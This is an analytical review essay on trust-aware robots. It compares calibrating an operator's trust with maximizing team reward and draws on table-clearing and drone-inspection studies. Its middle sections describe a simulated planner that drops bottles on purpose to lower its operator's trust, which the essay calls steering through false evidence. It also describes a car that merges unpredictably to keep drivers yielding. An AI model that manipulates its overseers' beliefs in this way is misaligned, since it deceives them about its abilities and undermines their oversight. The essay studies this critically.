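# Calibrated trust versus team reward as the objective of trust-aware robots

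## Trust, reliability and the two objectives

A trust-aware robot estimates how much a person trusts it and uses that estimate when choosing its actions. This person, the operator, works beside the robot or supervises it, and repeatedly decides whether to let it go ahead. *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) counts 101 papers from 2013 to 2023 that gave a robot or software agent a mathematical model of trust and tested it. Some of the models estimate the person's trust in the robot, and others the robot's trust in the person. Such models have seldom governed what a robot does, though that has begun to change. Once a robot's choices depend on the estimate, someone has to decide what purpose the estimate should serve.

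An operator watches a robot arm reach for a wine glass on a crowded table, and can either let it continue or step in and take the glass. The team earns 3 points if the arm clears the glass, loses 9 if it drops it, and earns nothing if the operator steps in. If the operator puts the arm's chance of success at $p$, the expected reward for letting it continue is $3p - 9(1-p)$, which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.75. An operator who puts the chance at 60% will therefore step in. If the true chance is 95%, the team misses out on 2.4 points on average. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) used these payoffs in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, and saw inexperienced participants stop an arm that could handle every object on the table because they were afraid it would drop the glass.

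A designer could build the arm to correct the operator's estimate, for instance by displaying its record with glasses, until the estimate rises from 60% to close to 95%. Or the designer could build it to earn the highest score and treat the operator's estimate as one more thing its actions can change. With a 95% arm and a timid operator, both designs raise the estimate. If the arm instead succeeds 80% of the time and the operator believes the rate is 99%, the operator lets it carry on, which is the right decision at these stakes. The first design would still correct the operator's belief, even though doing so would add nothing to the score.

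### What trust is, and when it is accurate

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on people and automatic systems, gives the usual definition of trust. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Beliefs about a machine shape this attitude, and the attitude shapes an intention, which may or may not lead to the act of reliance. The operator at the table relies on the arm by letting it carry on, and the user of a decision aid relies on it by following its advice. Reliability is the robot's actual probability of success on a given task in given conditions, so one robot has many reliabilities, perhaps 0.99 for a bottle in good light and much less for a wet glass.

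Builders of trust-aware robots usually define trust narrowly, as the operator's estimate of the robot's chance of success. This definition leaves out the machine's perceived purpose, which Lee and See also count among the grounds for trusting it, but it puts trust and reliability on the same scale. Trust above reliability is over-trust, and trust below it is under-trust. Lee and See illustrate over-trust with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let a malfunctioning navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. They illustrate under-trust with paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the controllers' benefit.

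It is not safe to assume by default that a new operator will trust a robot too much, or that they will trust it too little. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems*, argue that people with no record of a machine's performance commonly assume it is perfect, and that its first mistake ends this blind faith. The participants who guarded the wine glass, however, started with little trust in the robot.

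Calibrated trust is trust that matches reliability, but trust can match reliability on average and still be of little use in deciding which attempts to allow. Suppose a robot tries to grasp seven dry objects and three wet ones, and it always drops the wet ones and never the dry ones. An operator who gives every grasp a 70% chance of success is right on average but can't tell which three will fail. If a success earns one point and a drop loses one, this operator allows all ten grasps and the team scores 4. An operator who could tell wet objects from dry ones would allow only the seven dry grasps, and the team would score 7.

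The missing quality is resolution, which Lee and See define as how precisely trust differentiates levels of capability. Resolution is poor when a wide range of capability maps onto a narrow range of trust, as when trust is 70% for every grasp, whether its chance of success is 0 or 1. They also describe a related quality, specificity, which is whether trust attaches to a particular function of the machine or a particular moment, rather than to the whole system over the long run. People's trust can be fairly specific. In experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar but independent controllers.

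Recent work on decision aids applies the same standard to behavior. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and takes appropriate reliance to mean telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. A person who accepts all the advice of a highly accurate system will score well but won't meet this definition.

### Planning around something the robot cannot see

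Trust is inside the operator's head, and the robot has to infer it. The standard tool for planning with a hidden quantity is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each step the world is in some state, the robot picks an action, the state changes with certain probabilities, and the team receives a reward, which is just a number. Part of the state is hidden. In place of the hidden part the robot keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each value it might have. (This belief is the robot's, about the operator. The operator's own estimate of the robot is the trust.)

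The robot updates its belief about the operator's trust after each operator action. Suppose it starts with even odds on high and low trust, and that operators let it take the glass 90% of the time when trust is high and 30% of the time when trust is low. If the operator steps in, which has probability 0.1 under high trust and 0.7 under low trust, the probability of high trust drops from 0.5 to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.35) = 0.125.

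In a POMDP, the robot also plans ahead. It compares courses of action by their total expected reward, with later rewards discounted slightly. An action that earns almost nothing now can still be the best choice if it reveals or changes the operator's trust before a step where more is at stake.

An operator's next move could depend on everything that has happened so far, and a plan that covers every possible history soon becomes impossible to compute. Chen and colleagues avoid this by using a single number, trust, to summarize the history. Their approach depends on this simplification, which fits poorly with specificity. In their model, the operator's expectation of success can differ from object to object, but every expectation depends on the same trust value, so a failure with a wet glass changes what the operator expects for a dry bottle. They acknowledge that a measure with several dimensions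 might be more accurate.

A planner of this kind needs two models of the operator. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023), in which a supervisor can take over from a robot, builds its POMDP from the same two models that Chen and colleagues use.

The trust dynamics model describes how trust changes after the robot succeeds, fails or communicates. It is written $p(\theta_{t+1} \mid \theta_t, e_{t+1})$, the probability of each new level of trust $\theta_{t+1}$ given the old level $\theta_t$ and the latest event $e_{t+1}$. Of the papers that Vinanzi and colleagues collected, 54 use deterministic rules, in which the same inputs always give the same trust, and 28 use probabilistic ones. The model in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) also takes as input the robot's apology, explanation, promise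 or denial after a failure. Older evidence suggests that trust lags behind events. Lee and See report that a fault has its largest effect immediately and a residual effect that fades over time. They also report that an equation with this kind of inertia explained 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' patterns of reliance.

The trust-behavior model $\pi^H(a^H_t \mid x_t, a^R_t, \theta_t)$ gives the probability of each operator action $a^H_t$ given the visible state $x_t$, the robot's action $a^R_t$ and the operator's trust $\theta_t$. The nine-in-ten and three-in-ten figures above are a simple example of such a model.

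The two models form a loop in which trust affects whether the operator relies on the robot, and reliance affects what the operator sees. Lee and See point out that an operator who never engages an automatic controller learns little about it, so low trust can persist however good the controller is.

### The objectives in symbols

Write $\rho(x_t, a^R_t)$ for the robot's reliability when it attempts action $a^R_t$ in state $x_t$, and put trust on the same scale from 0 to 1. Lee and See give no formula for calibration, but a squared gap is a natural choice. A robot built for calibrated trust then minimizes

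$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t} \gamma^t \big(\theta_t - \rho(x_t, a^R_t)\big)^2,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value and $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, discounts later steps. Squaring case by case prevents over-trust in one grasp from cancelling under-trust in another. For the operator who gives all ten grasps 70%, the plain average of the gaps is zero while the average squared gap is 0.21, so this version of the objective penalizes poor resolution too.

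It also has a loophole, because a robot could close the gap by performing worse or by attempting only tasks where the operator's trust is already right. The designer therefore has to fix the set of tasks and define $\rho$ as the chance of success when the robot does its best.

A robot built for team reward maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(x_t, a^R_t, a^H_t),$$

where $r$ is the score for each step. Trust is part of the state, since the planner works with the pair $(x_t, \theta_t)$ and a belief about its second half, but $\theta_t$ appears nowhere in $r$. It matters only through the operator's actions. A change in trust that leaves those actions as they were is worth nothing, and a change that improves them is worth something whether it brings the operator closer to the truth or further away.

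People often confuse both with a third objective, making trust as high as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, \theta_t.$$

Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, had a robot arm help people pour chemicals. After each new movement, the operator chose whether it or the best one so far better promoted trust, and an algorithm used these choices to adjust the arm's speed, distance and height. The procedure doesn't check whether the added trust is deserved, though slower or more distant motion may well be safer and more comfortable. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, want designers to maximize trustworthiness instead, which they treat as a property of the robot, and let trust follow from it.

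Maximizing trust can also lower the score. In Chen and colleagues' simulation of an arm that was likely to drop the glass, a policy that maximized trust averaged −1.65 points and one that maximized reward averaged −1.36. The terms used in this literature do not reliably indicate which objective a robot has. Chen and colleagues say that their reward-maximizing policy "calibrates" trust, although no term in its reward measures the gap between trust and reliability.

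### How researchers measure trust

The formulas treat trust as a number between 0 and 1, but the common instruments do not measure it that way. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. Chen and colleagues used four questions on a seven-point scale, including one about how far the participant could count on the robot to do its job. A score of 5 out of 7 does not mean that the participant expects the robot to succeed 71% of the time, so researchers who want to compare trust with reliability must convert the score or ask for a percentage instead.

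Trust measures vary considerably in quality. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025) reports that 26.5% of the human-robot interaction studies it covered used questions written for the occasion, while 20.6% used validated instruments. The most popular scale has twelve items meant to measure a single dimension from distrust to trust. But when Scharowski and colleagues tested it on 1,485 people who watched trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems, the answers fitted two separate factors, one for trust and one for distrust. If this also holds for robots, a planner with a single $\theta$ combines two attitudes into one variable.

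Long questionnaires also interrupt the work, which is a problem when trust changes from one step to the next. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a three-item scale by McGrath and colleagues whose scores changed with a system's trustworthiness and predicted people's intention to rely on the system. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) asks participants to report their trust after every problem, which makes it possible to test whether the rating predicts how they treat the AI's next recommendation.

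Even a good rating of trust cannot measure calibration without separate evidence of how the system performs. Asking people whether their trust is well placed does not solve this problem. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, asked 342 AI users in South Korea that question, and those who trusted their system more also tended to rate their trust as better calibrated (a standardized coefficient of 0.63). An over-trusting user could easily give the same answers, and Rehman calls the result perceived calibration.

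Physiological and bodily signals can be collected without interrupting the operator to ask questions. Campagna and colleagues cite work that fed brain-wave recordings from construction tasks into a trust estimator. Their own system uses head direction, movement and reaction time, and it predicted the operator's choices between pairs of movements with 84% accuracy. They concede, however, that such choices do not measure absolute trust. The signals are also ambiguous, because some of the studies they draw on link more movement to unease with a robot, while others find that uneasy people freeze.

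Trust-aware planners mostly use reliance as their measure of trust, because a working robot can observe it without extra measurement. Its first weakness is that it also depends on the stakes. An operator who thinks the arm has a 60% chance of success will let it pick up a plastic bottle, since dropping it would do no harm, but will stop it from picking up a wine glass. Each decision shows at most whether the operator's trust is above or below some threshold. Lee and See list other influences unrelated to the machine's merits, including self-confidence, workload, and whether there is time to engage the automation.

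People can even rely heavily on systems they distrust. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) called AI systems terrible at mathematics but used them heavily, one of them because nothing else was available at two in the morning. Information can also improve people's beliefs about a system without changing their behavior. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which facts about an expert system helped people calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

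A robot that infers trust from reliance alone will therefore mistake an overworked operator for a trusting one. The harm depends on the robot's objective. A robot that maximizes team reward needs to predict what the operator will do, and it may predict this well enough even if it is wrong about the reasons. But a robot built to calibrate trust would try to correct a belief that the operator does not hold.

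## A table-clearing robot that raises or lowers trust to improve the team's score

The arm that reached for the wine glass in the opening example runs a planner called the trust-POMDP, which Chen and colleagues built to maximize team reward. If the arm can handle everything on the table, it clears the safe objects first, so that the operator will trust it with the glass later. If it is likely to drop the glass, it may drop some bottles on purpose, so that the operator won't trust it with the glass.

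The table holds three sealed bottles of water, a can of fish and the wine glass. At each step the arm starts towards one object. The operator can see which one it has chosen, and either leaves the arm alone or takes the object instead. This continues until the table is clear, and the team scores as follows:

| | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Arm fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
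| Operator steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the operator intervenes, the object is cleared, but this adds nothing to the team's score because the operator did the work. Dropping a bottle carries no penalty because the operator can pick it up, but dropping a can does, because its contents spill on the floor.

### Two models of the operator

The planner treats trust as one hidden whole number from 1 to 7. Its trust dynamics model has a separate rule for each kind of event $e$, such as a success with a bottle or an intervention on the glass:

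$$\theta_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\alpha_e \theta_t + \beta_e,\ \sigma_e^2).$$

The new trust level is a linear function of the old one, with slope $\alpha$ and intercept $\beta$, plus normally distributed noise. For example, with invented values of $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.4$ for a dropped bottle, an operator's trust would fall on average from 6 to 5.2, or from 3 to 2.8.

Chen and colleagues estimated the real coefficients from 222 online participants. Each watched a video of the arm starting towards an object, decided whether to step in, saw the outcome and then rated their trust. In one session the arm always succeeded, and in another it often failed. Successes raised trust and failures lowered it, while interventions left it unchanged or lowered it slightly. As in the invented example, a failure lowered trust more when trust was high.

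The trust-behavior model has two steps. Trust first determines the operator's expectation $b_j$ that the arm will succeed with object $j$, and this expectation then determines the probability $P$ that the operator leaves the arm alone:

$$b_j = S(\gamma_j \theta + \eta_j), \qquad P = S\big(b_j r^S_j + (1-b_j) r^F_j\big), \qquad S(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

$r^S_j$ and $r^F_j$ are the rewards for success and failure, $\gamma_j$ and $\eta_j$ are fitted to the data, and $S$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. For the glass, $P$ is $S(12b - 9)$. At the break-even expectation of 75%, the operator is equally likely to step in or not. An operator who expects a 60% chance of success leaves the arm alone 14% of the time, and one who expects a 95% chance leaves it alone 92% of the time.

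The rule is less convincing for bottles. The expected reward for leaving a bottle to the arm lies between 0 and 1, so $P$ lies between 50% and 73%. Even an operator with complete confidence in the arm would therefore take at least 27% of the bottles, because the rule puts the rewards straight into the sigmoid without a factor for how sharply people respond to them.

The data give only weak support for including trust in the rule. Chen and colleagues compared the rule with a version in which each $b_j$ stays constant. The log-likelihood, a measure of fit that is better when it is closer to zero, was −153.37 with trust and −156.40 without. But the version with trust has at least three more parameters, and the Akaike criterion subtracts one unit of log-likelihood for each, which cancels the gain. The same two figures appear in *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis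 and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work with data from only 76 people, so they probably don't reflect the full set of 222. The better evidence that trust matters comes from what happened when people worked with the planner.

### An arm that never fails

In both experiments with people, the arm succeeded at everything it tried, though the participants didn't know it would. In the online experiment, 201 people watched videos and chose when to step in. Another 20 worked beside a real arm and could press a button to stop it. The planner never received their trust ratings and relied on its own estimate of their trust.

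Half of the participants in each experiment worked with a planner that ignored trust. It modeled an operator's expectations as fixed, so waiting had no benefit, and the robot went for the most valuable objects first, in the order glass, can, bottles. With the trust-POMDP, the robot started with the bottles, then moved to the can and finally the glass. Operators have little reason to protect a bottle, so even a wary one will often let the arm take it, and each success makes the operator less likely to step in when the arm reaches for the glass.

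With the trust-POMDP, participants intervened on the glass 31% less often online and 71% less often with the real arm in the laboratory. They intervened on the can 54% less often online and never with the real arm. Total reward was significantly higher in both experiments, by 0.4 standard deviations online and 1.5 in the laboratory. Chen and colleagues attribute the smaller online effects to participants paying less attention and only watching videos. Each laboratory group had only ten people, so the 71% is a rough figure.

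The participants' average trust, however, did not differ significantly between the two planners. Chen and colleagues explain this partly by the greater influence of early events. Operators who let the arm take the glass at the start saw an impressive success, and their trust rose enough to make up for the operators who had stepped in. When they later fitted separate dynamics for early and late steps, the planner moved the can up to second in the order to benefit from the same effect.

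The arm's reliability was 1 for every object, so any increase in trust made an operator's trust more accurate. The trust-POMDP calibrated trust about as well as the planner that ignored trust, but it earned more reward because it attempted the glass after trust had risen instead of before. The evidence for equal calibration is weak, since a non-significant difference between small groups doesn't show that the groups were the same, and a rating out of 7 is not a probability of success. Still, the experiments show that a robot can gain a good deal of reward by managing trust without making its operators' trust noticeably more accurate.

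The arm's successes with the bottles were real and gave the operator a more accurate idea of how well it could handle the glass, so nothing in these experiments misled anyone. But the planner would assign those successes the same value if the arm were excellent with bottles and mediocre with glasses, as long as the team scored more when the operator left the glass to the arm.

A planner that only maximized trust would also have behaved much like the trust-POMDP here. Chen and colleagues thought that the two would be hard to distinguish in experiments of this size, and they needed 10,000 simulated runs to show that the trust-POMDP earned more. The objectives lead to clearly different behavior only when the arm can fail.

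### Failing on purpose

Chen and colleagues only simulated the case where the arm fails. They had learned from people how trust falls after a failure, but no one worked with an arm that followed the resulting plans.

The arm is programmed to drop the glass 90% of the time, so it is much better for the operator to step in. At first the arm had no way to fail deliberately, and the planner sent it for the glass straight away. Trust is fairly low at the start, so the operator is most likely to take over then. The operator's doubts about the glass are justified in this case, and the planner uses them before successes with other objects can weaken them.

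Chen and colleagues then allowed the arm to fail on purpose with any object, and cut the reward for a bottle from 1 to 0.3. The planner now began with the can to test the operator's trust. If the operator took the can, the planner estimated that trust was already low and went on to the glass without any deliberate failures. If the operator left the arm alone, it estimated that trust was high, dropped the bottles on purpose, and tried the glass last, when the operator had become more likely to step in.

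The trust-behavior model shows why the can is a good test of trust. Suppose an operator is equally likely to be trusting, with a 90% expectation of success for every object, or wary, with a 50% expectation. A trusting operator leaves the arm alone with the can 80% of the time and a wary one 27% of the time, so if the operator doesn't step in, the probability of high trust rises from 50% to 75%. The robot would learn almost nothing from a bottle worth 0.3, because a trusting operator would leave the arm alone 57% of the time and a wary one 54%. It would learn the most from the glass, but using the glass as a test risks the accident the planner is meant to prevent.

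The policy that maximizes trust never drops anything deliberately. It starts with the glass because the operator will probably step in and so won't see the arm fail. If the operator doesn't step in, an early failure still does less damage than a later one, because trust hasn't had time to rise. The averages given earlier, −1.65 points for this policy and −1.36 for the one that maximized reward, come from 10,000 simulated runs. The journal version gives averages of −1.67 and −1.33, and Chen and colleagues describe the difference between the two policies there as small, at a tenth of a standard deviation.

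Neither policy had calibration as its objective, so these figures don't show how a calibrating robot would have scored. They also don't show how much the deliberate failures contributed. To measure that, Chen and colleagues would have needed to run a policy that maximized reward but could not fail on purpose. Deliberate failure can't lower the expected score inside the simulation, because the planner chooses it only when it raises that score, but the increase could be tiny.

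### When a deliberate failure pays

If the operator leaves the glass to this arm, the team's expected reward is $0.1 \times 3 - 0.9 \times 9 = -7.8$, compared with 0 if the operator steps in. The expected reward therefore rises by 0.078 for each percentage point by which the planner raises the chance that the operator steps in.

Three bottles at 0.3 each are worth 0.9. Dropping all three increases the expected reward if it lowers the chance that the operator leaves the glass to the arm by more than $0.9/7.8$, or about 12 percentage points. At the original reward of 1 per bottle, the arm would give up 3 points, and the chance would have to fall by about 38 percentage points. This is presumably why Chen and colleagues reduced the reward before presenting the behavior. The baseline for the drop should be the operator's trust just before the first bottle, because the arm could also try the glass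 first and collect the bottles afterwards.

The calculation assumes that the operator would have left all three bottles to the arm. When the operator takes a bottle, the team loses that reward anyway, and the operator doesn't see a failure.

Under the sigmoid rule, an operator who expects the arm to succeed with the glass 95% of the time leaves the arm alone 92% of the time. If bottles are worth 0.3, the failures improve the team's score when they lower the operator's expectation below about 87%. If bottles are worth 1, the failures have to lower it to 76%. Both thresholds are far above the arm's true 10% chance of succeeding with the glass.

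With some operators, deliberate failure can never improve the team's score. If the operator puts the arm's chance of success with the glass below 58%, they already leave the arm alone less than 12% of the time, and even a perfect effect on trust would not make up for the 0.9 points lost. If each bottle is worth 1 point, the threshold is 71%. It therefore makes sense for the planner to test the operator's trust on the can before giving up any bottles.

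Real operators might not respond as the simulated ones did. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people solved six puzzles with a real robot that failed harmlessly in every second one. Average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 out of 7 after the first failure, but it made no significant difference whether a failure was the second or the third. Among the 18 people who saw the same kind of failure each time, trust rose a little after the second. If operators at the table reacted this way, the first dropped bottle would cause most of the fall in trust and the other two would add little. The comparison isn't exact, because these participants saw a successful puzzle between failures and knew in advance that the robot might make minor errors.

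The same study suggests that a silent arm would at least be effective at lowering trust. When the robot failed to grasp a piece, people trusted it less if it carried on as though nothing had happened than if it acknowledged a problem.

People may also dislike being managed. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026), 30 people drove alongside a simulated car that merged unpredictably to keep them yielding. The median trust rating was 2 out of 7, compared with 5 for a version that merged transparently.

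### Why not tell the operator?

Chen and colleagues agree that a robot should warn an over-trusting operator that it is likely to fail. They used failure as the warning because the arm could not speak. They add that people may ignore a spoken warning from a machine that has worked well so far, as some drivers do with Tesla's autopilot.

A robot arm that cannot speak can still show what it is unable to do. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) designed movements for a robot that cannot complete a task, such as lifting a cup that is too heavy. The hand stays on the cup while the elbow rises, imitating the lift. In a test of five such tasks, 120 people watched either these expressive movements or a robot that repeated its failed action three times. Of those who saw the expressive movements, 95% correctly identified what the robot was trying to do, compared with 60%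 of those who saw the repeated failures. The people who saw the expressive movements also ranked the true cause of the failure higher among the possible explanations.

The method would not work directly for the wine glass, because it covers tasks in which the hand gets stuck, not failures of grasping. But it still weakens the argument from silence. In this study, repeating a failure was the less effective way to explain a limitation, even though the robot was failing at the task in question. A dropped bottle is even less informative, because the failure is at a different task, which the arm can do.

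The rules of the table-clearing task matter as much as the robot's inability to speak. The arm had to keep attempting objects until the table was clear, so it couldn't leave the glass for the operator. An arm that could stop and wait would score 0 on the glass, the same as after an intervention, and would keep the reward for all three bottles. Much of the apparent value of failing deliberately comes from the arm's inability to stop.

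### Does this calibrate trust?

Chen and colleagues say that their policy calibrates trust, and they include the deliberate failures in that claim. This is reasonable for the glass, because the operator's expectation was much too high. The failures bring it closer to 10% and make the operator more likely to step in, as an accurately informed operator would.

Dropping bottles on purpose makes the operator's beliefs about the bottles less accurate. Suppose the arm never drops a bottle except on purpose, and the operator initially expects it to succeed 95% of the time with every object. After three dropped bottles, the operator expects success 60% of the time with a bottle and 75% with the glass. The error about the glass falls from 85 percentage points to 65, but the error about the bottles rises from 5 to 40. Averaged over the three bottles and the glass, the squared gap between trust and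 reliability rises from 0.18 to 0.23, so the operator's trust is less accurate overall. The team still gains 2.35 points on average, because the chance that the operator leaves the glass to the arm falls from 92% to 50%, which is worth 3.25 points, while dropping the bottles loses 0.9.

This is steering, because the arm changes the operator's belief by producing false evidence about what it can do. It might be harmless if the partnership ended when the table was clear, but if they worked together again the next day, the operator might take bottles that the arm could have handled.

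Measuring trust with a single number hides the problem. If the arm always succeeds with the can as well, its average reliability across all five objects is 82%. An operator whose general trust falls from 95% to 82% therefore looks perfectly calibrated. But if the operator also expects 82% reliability for each object, that is 72 percentage points too high for the glass and 18 too low for everything else. In the previous section's terms, the operator's trust then has the right average but zero resolution.

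Since every expectation depends on the single number $\theta$, the planner also can't represent an operator who learns that the arm is good with bottles and bad with glasses. It can reduce trust in the arm's handling of the glass only by reducing trust in the arm generally.

### People judge a robot task by task

Three of the trust-POMDP's designers later tested whether trust is a single quantity. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) asked 32 people how much they trusted a household robot with particular tasks. Some tasks involved picking up objects, such as a soda bottle or a glass cup, and others moving around a room. Each participant watched the robot succeed twice or fail twice at similar tasks, then rated their trust again. Their trust in the robot on the task they had watched differed by only 0.28 points out of 7 from their trust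 in it on other tasks of the same kind, but by 1.78 points from their trust in it on tasks of the other kind.

The participants also answered a general trust questionnaire by Muir, the source of the four questions that Chen and colleagues used. Its scores correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with trust in tasks of the same kind and difficulty as those they had just watched, but only at 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in the other kind of task. A general score that accurately predicts how an operator will treat the next bottle can therefore still be a poor predictor of whether they will let the robot cross the room.

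This evidence mostly supports the trust-POMDP for table clearing. Bottles and glasses both have to be picked up, so failures with one should affect trust in the other. But in a parallel experiment with a simulated self-driving car, people who had watched it succeed at a task extended their trust more readily to easier tasks (a difference of 1.25 points) than to harder ones (2.43 points). A planner that builds trust with bottles may therefore overestimate how much that trust will carry over to a wine glass. Failures seemed to carry over more readily to harder tasks, which would help an arm that drops bottles on purpose, but this result was not statistically significant. The participants also saw only two demonstrations each and had nothing at stake.

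Soh and colleagues conclude that trust is more than a single number, and they list the trust-POMDP among the models that treat it as one. They replace the number with a function that gives a level of trust for each task. In one version, the operator starts with a rough expectation for each task and updates it by Bayes' rule, and a measure of similarity between tasks determines how much a success or failure on one changes trust in the others. A failure with a bottle would lower trust in the robot's handling of other bottles the most, its handling of a glass somewhat less, and its navigation hardly at all. Their models predicted people's trust in unfamiliar tasks better than earlier single-number models did. A planner with such a model could predict that dropping bottles would make the operator wrong about how well the robot handles them, but the inaccuracy itself would affect the planner's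 choices only if its reward included accuracy.

Operators also form views about what a robot is trying to do. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, Xie, Bodala and colleagues asked 400 people whether to let a drone choose its own targets or to take control at a small cost, and told half of them that the other player was a robot. In that group, a combination of overall trust, the drone's perceived ability and its perceived appetite for risk explained the decisions better than overall trust alone. People who preferred risky options were more willing to delegate to a drone that seemed to prefer them too, while cautious people were less willing to delegate to such a drone.

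The trust-POMDP does not model such judgments. Chen and colleagues assume that operators will not expect the robot to deceive them and will base their trust mainly on its apparent ability. Deliberate failure works only while that assumption holds. An operator who knew the robot's policy would take a dropped bottle as a sign that the robot considers them too trusting, and would learn nothing from it about how well the arm can grip.

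## An inspection drone that warns an operator who relies on it too much

The table-clearing arm dropped bottles because it had no other way to tell the operator that it would probably drop the glass. A robot with a screen can display a warning. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested such warnings with a simulated drone that inspects roads for potholes. Their system tracks which inspections the operator leaves to the drone and warns the operator only when they seem to rely on the drone too much.

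The operator flies the drone along a road with 30 checkpoints, ten of which have potholes. At each checkpoint the operator presses one of two buttons. "Auto" leaves the inspection to the drone, and the screen shows the drone's verdict next to a photograph of the road. "Manual" shows only the photograph, which the operator has to judge. An indicator at the bottom of the screen always shows the drone's current reliability.

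### Detecting over-trust from the operator's choices

Okamura and Yamada wanted to detect over-trust without stopping the flight to ask about it, so they defined it by the operator's choices. As before, $\theta$ is trust and $\rho$ is reliability. Write $h$ for the operator's actual chance of success when inspecting manually, and $\hat h$ for the operator's own estimate of that chance. The operator over-trusts the drone when

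$$\theta > \hat h \quad \text{and} \quad h > \rho,$$

and under-trusts it when

$$\theta < \hat h \quad \text{and} \quad h < \rho.$$

An over-trusting operator thinks the drone is better at the task than they are when it is actually worse. The first inequality comes from the operator's choice, because someone who presses "Auto" presumably expects the drone to do better than they would. The second doesn't depend on what the operator thinks, so the system needs separate estimates of how well the drone and the operator perform. In the experiment, the researchers set $\rho$ themselves and designed the photographs so that people would usually judge them correctly.

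The system flags every checkpoint at which the operator chooses "Auto" even though $h > \rho$, and it warns the operator if the current checkpoint and at least one of the previous two are flagged. During a storm, an operator who chooses Auto, Manual, Auto therefore gets a warning at the third checkpoint, but one who chooses Auto, Manual, Manual, Auto gets no warning at the fourth. The warning appears just after the operator presses "Auto".

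Okamura and Yamada interrupt the operator because they think over-trust tends to sustain itself. Operators revise their trust when they see new evidence, but they see little of it while they keep making the same choice. Lee and See made the same point about under-trust.

The experiment compared four warnings, which Okamura and Yamada call trust calibration cues: a red triangle, a tone that fell from 400 to 250 hertz, the written message "This choice might not be a good idea", and an animated drone with cartoon eyes.

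### What happened in the storm

Okamura and Yamada recruited 194 people online and analysed the 116 who inspected at least 15 checkpoints in time. The other 78 had let the drone stray from the road, so the results apply to people who could manage the controls. All participants had read that the average person judges 75% of the photographs correctly, and that the drone's inspections were very reliable but could get worse with the weather.

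For the first six checkpoints the weather was good and the drone was right 90% of the time. Then a thunderstorm began, the screen darkened, and the drone's reliability dropped to 50%, which the indicator showed. People who inspected manually were right 81% of the time in good weather and 86% in the storm, so "Manual" became a much better choice than relying on the drone. The storm figures below cover the tenth to fifteenth checkpoints.

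| Cue | People | Manual, good weather | Manual, storm | $d'$, storm | Accuracy, storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 15% | 22% | 0.38 | 60% |
| Red triangle | 18 | 11% | 37% | 0.52 | 62% |
| Falling tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 0.61 | 65% |
| Written message | 29 | 17% | 63% | 0.92 | 72% |
| Cartoon drone | 19 | 20% | 37% | 0.54 | 62% |

Without a cue, operators hardly changed their behavior, although they could see the storm and the indicator. The rate at which they switched to manual inspection rose from 15% to 22%, which was not a statistically significant increase. All four groups with cues switched significantly more often once the storm began, but only the written message produced a significantly higher rate than no cue.

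The column headed $d'$ measures how well the operator and drone together told roads with potholes from roads without them. Accuracy alone can be misleading here, because someone who reported "no pothole" every time would be right at two-thirds of the checkpoints without detecting anything. Signal detection theory, which deals with finding signals in noise, avoids this by comparing the hit rate $H$, the share of potholes reported, with the false-alarm rate $F$, the share of sound roads reported as having potholes:

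$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If the two rates are equal, $d'$ is zero, however high they are. For an inspector who is no more inclined to report a pothole than to report a sound road, a $d'$ of 0.38 means finding 58% of the potholes and raising a false alarm on 42% of the sound roads. With a $d'$ of 0.92, the same inspector would find 68% and raise a false alarm on 32%.

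The written message and no cue differed significantly in $d'$ but not in accuracy, where a test across all five groups gave a p-value of 0.18. But both accuracy figures are within two percentage points of what we would expect from how often operators inspected checkpoints manually. Operators with no cue inspected 22% of the checkpoints manually, at 86% accuracy, and left the rest to a drone that was right half the time. That should make them right at 58% of checkpoints, and they were right at 60%. Operators who saw the message inspected 63% manually, which should make them right at 73%, and they were right at 72%. The message therefore probably improved accuracy, but six checkpoints per person were too few to show it reliably. Even so, operators who saw the message gained only about half the accuracy they could have gained by inspecting everything themselves in the storm.

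### Was it trust that changed?

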